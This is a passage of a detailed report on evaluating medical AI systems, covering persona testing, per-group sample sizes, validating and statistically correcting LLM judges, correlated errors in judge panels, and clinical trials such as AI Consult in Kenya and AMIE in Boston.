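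Developers often create simulated patients from different groups with persona prompts, which instruct a model to write as a particular kind of person. The model may produce a stereotype of the group. Gourabathina and colleagues cite work showing that language models associate African American English with racial stereotypes, and a model told to play a Black patient could draw on the same associations. Their own study used typos and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience of technology. Real patients with limited English may also misunderstand a question or leave out a symptom they can't describe, which these changes to the text don't reproduce.

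A persona test can reveal faults even if the persona doesn't write like the patients it represents. If dramatic wording changes a system's advice, that is a fault whether or not the wording is typical of any group. But a system that passes may still serve the group badly, because its members may write in ways the persona doesn't. Seshadri and colleagues could detect the gap for speakers of African American Vernacular English only because they recruited real speakers.

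Questions from people who know the language also need checking. One of the Hausa questions about traditional remedies used *agbo*, a word from Yoruba, another Nigerian language. Some models' answers showed confusion about the word, so the question was a weaker test of medical judgment.

### How many cases each group needs

A test needs a minimum number of cases from each group, which depends on the size of the difference it should detect. The usual formula for comparing two rates, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is approximately

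n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent cases per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. Detecting a difference between 1% and 10% takes roughly 100 cases per group. Detecting one between 2% and 4% takes about 1,100, even with a perfect judge. If the judge identified only 40% of the harms in both groups, the measured rates would be 0.8% and 1.6%, and detecting the difference would take about 2,900 cases per group.

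Random sampling is an inefficient way to reach these numbers. To get 100 cases from a group that makes up 2% of patients, a developer would have to sample about 5,000 cases. It is cheaper to recruit extra cases from the group and then weight the results by each group's real share of patients when calculating the overall rate. Even if none of those 100 cases produces a harmful answer, the harm rate in that group could still be as high as 3%, based on the rule of three at 95% confidence.

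Adding cases doesn't correct for a judge whose accuracy differs between groups, so clinicians also have to label enough harmful answers in each group to measure the judge's sensitivity there. In the earlier example, 4% of Group B's answers were harmful, so clinicians would need to read about 1,000 of them to find 40 harmful ones. If the judge caught 16 of those 40, its estimated sensitivity would be 40%, plus or minus about 15 points. The 1.6% harm rate measured by the judge for Group B would then correspond to a true rate between 2.9% and 6.4%.

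## Testing and correcting a judge before relying on its scores

Correcting a judge's scores requires knowing how often it is wrong, and published studies rarely measure this well. Of the 49 studies reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 13 used no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Tests for bias were rarer, and 36 of the 49 studies reported none.

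| What the researchers tested | Studies (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Whether the order of answers changes the verdict | 3 |
| Whether the judge favours its own model family | 2 |
| Whether it favours long answers | 1 |
| Demographic fairness | 1 |
| Whether it separates minor errors from life-threatening ones | 0 |
| Whether its verdicts stay stable over time | 0 |

Some researchers may have run checks they didn't report. Only one of the 49 studies had reached routine use. But according to the review, commercial use goes well beyond the published studies, and vendors rarely disclose how they tested their judges.

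### The MedJUDGE proposal

The review proposes a framework called MedJUDGE, in which the amount of testing depends on how much damage a wrong verdict could do.

| Risk tier | Use of the judge | Limit on wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A (low) | Research and teaching, with no direct effect on care | 30% |
| B (moderate) | Support work that a person checks before clinical use, such as reviewing record summaries | 10% |
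| C (high) | Verdicts that may directly inform care, such as triage or medication alerts | 5% |

Every judge must first pass three tests. Its scores should vary by less than 5% when either the order of the content or the marking scale changes. The correlation between score and length should be below 0.2 among answers of controlled quality.

Five further tests cover demographic bias, severity, favouritism towards the judge's own model family, stability after guidelines or models change, and accuracy across specialties. The severity test uses known errors ranging from minor to life-threatening. In tiers B and C, a hospital should not deploy a judge until it has tested every dimension that the framework classes as critical.

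MedJUDGE also recommends using a judge from a different model family than the system under test, such as a Llama or Qwen judge for a GPT system. For Tiers B and C, it recommends a panel of judges from several families.

The reviewers describe the pass marks as "starting points rather than validated standards", because no data from clinical tasks exist to set them. They based the 30% limit on a macro F1 of 0.73 between HealthBench's physicians, which they treat as a disagreement rate of about 27%. Subtracting macro F1 from 1 doesn't give a disagreement rate, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

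A larger problem is that a judge can meet these limits and still be dangerous. If a judge gave every answer full marks, its scores would not change with order, format or length. The hypothetical judge described earlier, which passed all 20 severe errors among 1,000 answers, was wrong only 2% of the time, well within the limit for tier C. MedJUDGE's severity test could expose such a judge, but the framework sets no pass mark for that test.

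### Building a validation set

To measure a judge's mistakes, a developer needs a validation set, a set of answers that clinicians have already labelled. The first step is to define harm and its levels of severity in writing. Without a written definition, two careful clinicians can apply different standards, as the Hausa raters did when they disagreed about evasive replies to emergencies.

At least two clinicians should grade each answer without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdict, and a third can settle disagreements. The Mayo Clinic study worked this way. Developers should keep the original labels because they show how often the clinicians agreed before discussion.

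MedJUDGE's rule for panel size is to keep adding clinicians until one more changes the agreement statistic by less than about 0.05. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), which introduces a judge trained on physicians' scores, reports that other graders can struggle to reproduce results from small physician panels, even with the published scoring criteria.

**Developers should test a judge on both real answers and planted errors.** A random sample of real answers shows how often harm occurs and how often the judge raises false alarms. It will contain few severe errors, so developers also plant some. They should keep results on planted and natural errors separate because planted errors may be easier to spot.

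**Evaluators should report a judge's results by error severity and patient group.** Suppose a judge catches 240 of 300 harmful answers, a sensitivity of 80%. It could have caught 216 of 240 moderate errors (90%) but only 24 of 60 severe ones (40%). Sensitivity can also differ this much between languages or age groups.

A judge that does several tasks needs to be tested on each one. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used separate judges for narrow tasks, such as listing the diagnoses in an answer and deciding whether a model had echoed a clinician. A clinician checked every judge, and each had a sensitivity of at least 96% and a positive predictive value of at least 95%. These results apply to extracting information and don't show that the same model could recognise unsafe advice.

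**The developer should hold back part of the set** to test the final version of the judge, and use the rest to improve its instructions. All answers about the same patient or case should stay in the same part, since near-copies make the test too easy. If the developer changes the instructions because of the held-out results, the next test needs new cases. Fox and colleagues found that rewritten instructions improved results on the consultations used to choose them but worsened results on new ones.

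Even a held-out test can look more precise than it is. Collaco and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if every Mayo Clinic exchange were independent, but the exchanges came from only 112 patients, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than reported.

**A judge needs retesting after every change.** A new judge model, a reworded prompt or a revised rubric can change the error rates. MedJUDGE recommends locking the model version and rerunning the full validation before adopting an update. Between updates, the hospital regularly runs a fixed set of cases with known answers and investigates if the results move by more than 5% from the baseline. These cases can reveal a change in the judge, but not a change in the questions patients ask.

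### How many severe cases it takes

The number of severe cases determines how precisely a developer can measure sensitivity. For a sensitivity near 80% and a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points, the usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.10² ≈ 62

If severe harm occurs once in 1,000 outputs, a random sample would need about 62,000 outputs to contain 62 such cases. Clinicians would need more than 10,000 hours to label that many outputs at ten minutes each, so the only realistic options are to plant errors or deliberately select high-risk cases.

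Sixty-two cases still give only a rough estimate of the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches 50 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 69% to 89%. Halving the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 246 cases. Measuring sensitivity separately in five patient groups, with the original 10-point margin, takes 62 cases per group, or 310 in total. Ten rewordings of the same overdose don't count as ten independent cases.

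The developer also needs labels on acceptable answers to measure false alarms. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 acceptable answers. These are easy to find because nearly every answer in a random sample is acceptable, but clinicians still have to read them.

### Correcting the flag rate

Once a developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity (the share of acceptable answers it correctly passes), they can estimate the true harm rate from the share of answers it flags. Let *h* be the true harm rate and *f* the flag rate. Flags come from harmful answers that the judge catches and acceptable answers that it wrongly flags:

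f = h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *h* gives

f = h × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

h = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

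Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% flags 6% of answers. The corrected harm rate depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 97% | 3.9% |
| 96% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 94% | 0% |

At a specificity of 97%, for example, the estimated rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. A specificity below 94% would make the estimate negative, which can happen by chance or because the specificity was measured on answers unlike the ones the judge is now grading. An error in the sensitivity matters less here. Lowering it from 80% to 70%, with specificity still at 97%, raises the estimate only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

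A corrected rate therefore needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + h² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, *n* is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and harmful answers in the validation set. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term.

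In the example with 97% specificity, suppose the judge grades 100,000 answers and clinicians have labelled 62 harmful and 500 acceptable ones. The estimated harm rate is 3.9%, plus or minus 1.9 points. Labelling four times as many harmful answers leaves the margin at 1.9 points, while labelling four times as many acceptable ones reduces it to 1.1. A developer needs severe cases to learn whether the judge catches them, but the precision of a low harm rate estimate depends mostly on the number of labelled acceptable answers.

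Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true accuracy rates. At all but a few of those rates, intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, as intended.

### Prediction-powered inference

In the other main method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), clinicians label a random sample of answers, and the developer measures how far the judge's average is from the clinicians' on that sample. The developer then adjusts the judge's average on all the other answers by the same amount. PPI doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

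Suppose clinicians find 3.9% of 1,000 randomly chosen answers harmful and the judge flags 6.0% of the same answers. The judge's rate is then 2.1 percentage points too high. If it flags 6.4% of 100,000 further answers, the PPI estimate is 6.4 − 2.1 = 4.3%. The method works for marks as well as flags. The jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* also needed adjustment because it was consistently stricter than the expert panels, so the researchers calibrated it using 300 panel scores.

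Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. A separate comparison, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), confirmed that the intervals were reliable where those from an earlier method were not. A poor judge widens the intervals, sometimes beyond the width of those from the clinicians' labels alone.

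Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a refinement that avoids this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

Estimate = clinicians' rate + λ × (judge's rate on other answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge's scores out of the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The method uses the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise. For the judge in this example, that value is about 0.5, which gives 3.9 + 0.5 × (6.4 − 6.0) = 4.1%.

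*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods mathematically and in simulations. It proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when samples are large. The table applies the paper's formulas to a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It assumes a harm rate of 3.9%, 1,000 randomly chosen answers labelled by clinicians, and a very large number of other answers graded only by the judge.

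| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' labels alone | ±1.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.5 |
| PPI | ±1.2 |
| PPI++ | ±0.9 |

In this case, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and counting only the harms that clinicians found. PPI++ does better, adding about as much precision as having clinicians label another 650 answers. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on users' preferences between chatbots, none was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

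The Rogan-Gladen correction works better than PPI when the validation set deliberately contains a higher share of harmful answers than real use, as a set with planted errors does. Suppose half the answers in the validation set are harmful, and the judge flags 80% of those and 3% of the rest. It then flags 41.5% overall, which is 8.5 points too few. PPI would add those 8.5 points to the 6% the judge flags in real use, giving 14.5%, nearly four times the true rate in real use. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the harm rate differs between the two sets, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

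Planted errors may violate that condition because the judge may catch them more often than natural ones. If it caught 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, the corrected estimate would be 1.9% when the true rate was 3.9%. It is safest to use planted errors to find what the judge misses and a separate random sample to estimate how often harm occurs.

Clinicians doing routine review tend to look at the answers that worry someone, so their labels usually aren't a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference (PPI) to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label. Newer versions of PPI can handle such influence, but they have to account for how the items were chosen.

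### Why one correction may not fit two systems

Developers often use a judge to compare two systems or two versions of one system. Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them to correct both scores can reverse the result. Suppose an update reduces a chatbot's true harm rate from 4% to 3%, but also makes its answers longer, which lowers the judge's specificity from 97% to 95%. With sensitivity still at 80%, the judge flags 6.1% of the old answers and 7.3% of the new ones. Correcting both with the old error rates gives harm rates of 4% and 5.5%, so the update appears to have made the chatbot more harmful.

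*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions. For each judge and model, Fiedler calculated sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

| Subject | Judge | Marking Gemma 3 | Marking Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
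| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one when the difference between systems was large enough.

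The Rogan-Gladen formula also divides by the sum in the table, so a small sum magnifies every error in the calculation. When the sum is 0.09, a one-percentage-point error in the flag rate becomes an 11-point error in the corrected rate. Fiedler recommends reporting this sum, with a confidence interval, for every system compared. If the judge is poor, using another correction may not be enough, and developers should treat every estimate cautiously.

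A developer who replaces the model behind a chatbot needs clinicians to label the new model's answers, even if the judge and its prompt haven't changed. Once tests show that the judge's error rates are stable across a set of systems, the developer can reuse those rates for later comparisons among those systems.

### What a panel of judges adds

Using several judges is another common response to a judge's errors. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users showing signs of psychosis, cites earlier work in which panels beat single judges.

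The theoretical case assumes that the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 6.1%

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* estimates that if the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.6, a majority of the judges would be wrong 11.4% of the time. The 0.6 is a guess based on a finding that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which isn't a correlation between their errors.

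Two studies have since measured the correlation directly, though not on medical answers. They convert it into an effective number of judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had been labelled by 100 people. On the first dataset, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

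| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the same labels to identify that judge and to score it. The best judge also differed between MNLI and SNLI. A panel can protect a developer who has no labels from choosing a bad judge. Kohli notes that an earlier study favourable to panels compared them with the average judge.

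Newer models are more accurate, but they still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Each model chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. Choosing a judge from another model family can still reduce favouritism towards the system under test, but it doesn't ensure that the judge will detect the system's errors.

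Adding five small, weaker open models to a panel of six of the newest models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok together (91.5% versus 93.3%). Weak judges may make different mistakes from strong ones because they make more mistakes overall.

Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges grade 100 answers, a developer might treat the 1,000 verdicts as independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons, this produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each answer once.

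Judges share errors of this kind on medical data too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes 84 medical and non-medical items on which a cheaper type of judge was confidently wrong. Three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these items and repeated the error in 218, compared with about 121 expected. Another judge of the cheaper type made confident errors on HealthBench. In a sample of 12 of those errors, the physicians had been unanimous on 11, so ambiguous cases can't explain most of them.

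Panels have helped with some medical tasks, as when the ten-model jury checked whether facts appeared in summaries. But a majority vote may be the wrong rule for severe errors, because it passes a dangerous answer that only one of three judges catches. Sending an answer to a clinician if any judge flags it would catch more of these errors. If three judges each have 80% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, this rule would raise sensitivity to 99% and the false-alarm rate to nearly 9%. If all three miss the same 20% of harmful answers, sensitivity stays at 80% under either rule.

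Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. When they did this on eight sets of factual claims, they chose a plain majority vote every time. Developers can also use the same labels to check whether the panel outperforms its best member. If it doesn't, they can run one judge and spend the savings on more clinician labels.

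## Clinical studies needed before and after deployment

Even an LLM judge that made no mistakes would grade only text. The text helps a patient only if a clinician reads it, believes it and changes the treatment plan, and the patient then follows the new plan. In the Oxford study, models that could name the right condition on their own were little help to the people who consulted them.

Clinicians also do not always follow good advice, and even a perfect LLM judge would not detect this by scoring the advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes during visits at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the program's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly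 safe and appropriate. But the clinicians who received the warnings followed them fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Researchers therefore need studies in clinics to find out whether a system helps patients. If they run these studies in stages, the early ones expose few or no patients to risk.

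| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on local records | Whether the output suits the clinic's patients, drugs and guidelines | Whether the system copes with live, half-finished records |
| Silent trial | How the system performs on current cases, and how often it raises an alarm | Whether anyone would act on the output |
| Supervised pilot | Whether patients and staff can use it, and what commonly goes wrong | Whether patients do better with it |
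| Randomised or stepped trial | Whether patients do better than they would without it | Rare harms, small patient groups and late effects |
| Monitoring after release | Whether problems appear as models, staff and patients change | What would have happened without the system |

### Local records and silent trials

In a retrospective test, clinicians check the system's output on past cases from the clinic that plans to use it. Penda ran a similar test in 2024 on an early version of AI Consult, which its clinicians were already using on request. Its quality team reviewed 100 random cases and scored the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to score. By the rule of three, finding no harmful advice in 99 cases rules out only rates of harmful advice above about 3%, so the review was a reasonable basis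 only for further testing.

Past records also contain only what a clinician thought to ask and write down, so testing a system on them can't show whether it would have identified a missing question during the visit.

A silent trial runs the system on current patients but hides its output from the people treating them. Researchers later compare the output with what the clinicians did and what happened to the patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the rollout of a later version of AI Consult. Half the clinicians could see its warnings, while the other half had the program in silent mode, which stored the warnings without displaying them.

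In the silent group, where clinicians didn't see the warnings, about 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, the most serious kind. A clinic could measure this before interrupting anyone, but it would have to show clinicians the warnings to learn how they react. At first, clinicians who saw the warnings left nearly as many unresolved. Their share fell to 20% after Penda made the software more reliable, coached its staff and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues.

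Penda also found after launch that the program responded much more slowly when many clinicians used it at once. A silent trial at full scale could have exposed this earlier.

Hiding the output raises an ethical problem when the output is right. One patient in the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after AI Consult stored several red warnings to examine the heart and lungs more closely. Korom and colleagues concluded that following these warnings might have prevented the lapse in care. Red warnings appeared in so many visits that their presence before one death is weak evidence that the program would have saved the patient. Still, anyone planning a silent trial should decide in advance whether a clinician outside the care team will read the most serious warnings as they arrive.

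A silent trial can't fully test a patient-facing chatbot, because what a patient types next depends on the chatbot's last reply. A hidden chatbot could draft replies while a nurse chats with a patient, but it couldn't lead the conversation.

### Testing advice that never reaches the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied how community health workers respond to a language model's feedback without letting the workers' care plans affect patients' care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, the health workers examined patients and wrote plans, which they could revise after the model commented on them. A physician independently examined the same patients, treated them, and later rated both versions of each plan without being told which one the model had influenced.

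The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate was less than one percentage point lower in the revised plans.

Three academic physicians then reviewed the notes of 59 patients, chosen because the treating physician had rated the original plan very harmful or had seen a large change in harm after revision. Two of the three read each patient's notes.

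| Who rated the plans | Patients | Change in plans with any error | Change in plans risking long-term harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 450 | −0.9 points | −0.9 points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 59 selected | −3.6 points | −6.5 points |
| Academic physicians who read the notes | Same 59 | −15.8 points | −8.4 points |

Only the academic physicians' differences were statistically significant. Their ratings aren't necessarily wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would help them.

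Laboratory tests provided evidence that didn't depend on either group's opinion. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but more tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. They didn't find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. Nearly 11% of the patients tested for anaemia had it. The original plans missed it in 10.0% of patients, and the revised plans in 9.8%.

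Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 assess the harm in the plans. Its ratings, like those of the physicians who had examined the patients, showed a small reduction in harm that wasn't statistically significant, although it rated far more plans harmful to begin with. The LLM judge therefore estimated the effect reasonably well in this study, while the experts who read the notes judged it much more favourably. The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts, since they saw only the selected patients.

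The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers two private clinics. Its design is useful far beyond these clinics because it can show that a popular tool changes many decisions without improving them, before those decisions affect anyone.

### A supervised pilot in Boston

AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical consultations, moved from simulated patients and actors to real patients in 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

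A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including possible clinical harm or a patient in distress. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to review everything before recruiting more. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up in three. In one, the physician checked for signs of an emergency. In another, the physician explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

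Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had included it among its suggestions in 88 of the 98 cases they could analyse and ranked it first in 55. Physicians who compared AMIE's management plans with the doctors' plans found no significant difference in safety, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

These results were less favorable to AMIE than those of the earlier simulations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), AMIE and primary care physicians consulted with patient actors in 149 scenarios. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE's diagnoses and management plans were better than the physicians' in the simulated studies. In Boston, its diagnoses were about as good as the physicians'. However, both sides of the comparison had changed. The physicians in the simulations could only type, while those in Boston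 could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript.

Real patients also trusted AMIE less than the actors had. Fewer than half agreed that it seemed honest and trustworthy or that it would keep their information confidential. But physicians rated its conversations more highly than in the earlier work, which used an older model. The simulations therefore predicted physicians' opinions better than patients'.

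The study had no safety stops in 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying Gemini model with a faster one because responses had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but each version had only about 50 conversations, too few to rule out a rate of up to 6%.

The patients were a selected group too. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and required English and a laptop or desktop computer. Even so, two people who started a conversation wanted help with a pregnancy or mental health concern that didn't match the reason for their booking. After release, some patients will bring AMIE problems that its operators meant to exclude.

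No patient needed to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that chatbots used without human oversight may underestimate how urgent a problem is. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

### AI Consult: better notes, uncertain benefit

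The Kenyan studies followed far more patients. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who could see AI Consult's warnings with 18,990 visits to clinicians who couldn't. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians to these groups within each of 15 clinics. Using the visit notes, 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the notes using the same instructions.

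| Type of error | Reduction according to physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with one another. Kappa for whether a history contained an error was 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and physicians and 0.26 between physicians. Yet GPT-4.1's estimate of the reduction in treatment errors was about 70% higher than the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest one reason is that AI Consult is itself a language model that reads notes, so clinicians who respond to its warnings may learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

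The physicians also had only the notes to judge from. Clinicians with access to AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Some other outcomes were also hard to interpret. For example, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff helped write it.

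The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured outcomes more carefully. It ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, clinicians with a three-year diploma. The researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learns from the warnings will use that knowledge with later patients. Callers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in.

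The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment is reasonable because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult group and 9% of the control group. But the raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, so neither result is firm evidence of benefit or harm.

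The notes improved again. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. Anyone relying on ratings of the notes, whether from physicians or LLM judges, would have expected a clearer benefit to patients than the trial found.

The trial could still have missed a worthwhile effect because it was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.7% would take about 47,000 patients per group, based on the earlier formula for comparing two rates and the trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

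The effect might also be larger elsewhere, for three reasons. The trial added no coaching or incentives to follow the warnings, although the earlier study had found larger effects once Penda introduced them. Penda's care was already closely audited, which left less to improve. The program ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

An organisation that has already decided to introduce a system everywhere can run a stepped trial instead. Each clinic eventually gets the system, but in random order, so researchers can compare clinics that have switched with those still waiting. They have to separate the system's effect from other changes over the same months, such as a malaria season.

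### What each stage can detect about rare harms

Even a trial with nearly 10,000 patients provides little evidence about harms that are rare or confined to a small group. The table shows the highest rate of harm still plausible at 95% confidence after a study in which nobody was harmed. It uses the trial's share of patients over 55, which was only 1.4% in the AI Consult group.

| Patients exposed to the system | Highest plausible rate, all patients | Patients over 55 | Highest plausible rate, over 55 |
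|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a small pilot) | 1 in 33 | 1 or 2 | No useful limit |
| 4,693 (the AI Consult group) | 1 in 1,600 | 64 | 1 in 21 |
| 400,000 (a year of visits to Penda) | 1 in 133,000 | 5,500 | 1 in 1,800 |

These limits assume that someone recognises every harm, although harm from bad advice often looks like an illness getting worse. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths to AI Consult, but they could have missed a subtle contribution.

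Comparing the two groups avoids having to decide what caused each event, but it requires even more patients. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it were hospitalised or died. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to a near doubling. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

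Recruiting extra members of a small group is especially important when earlier studies excluded them. The Boston pilot excluded pregnant patients, so without a separate study they would first use AMIE after its release, with no physician watching.

### Monitoring after release

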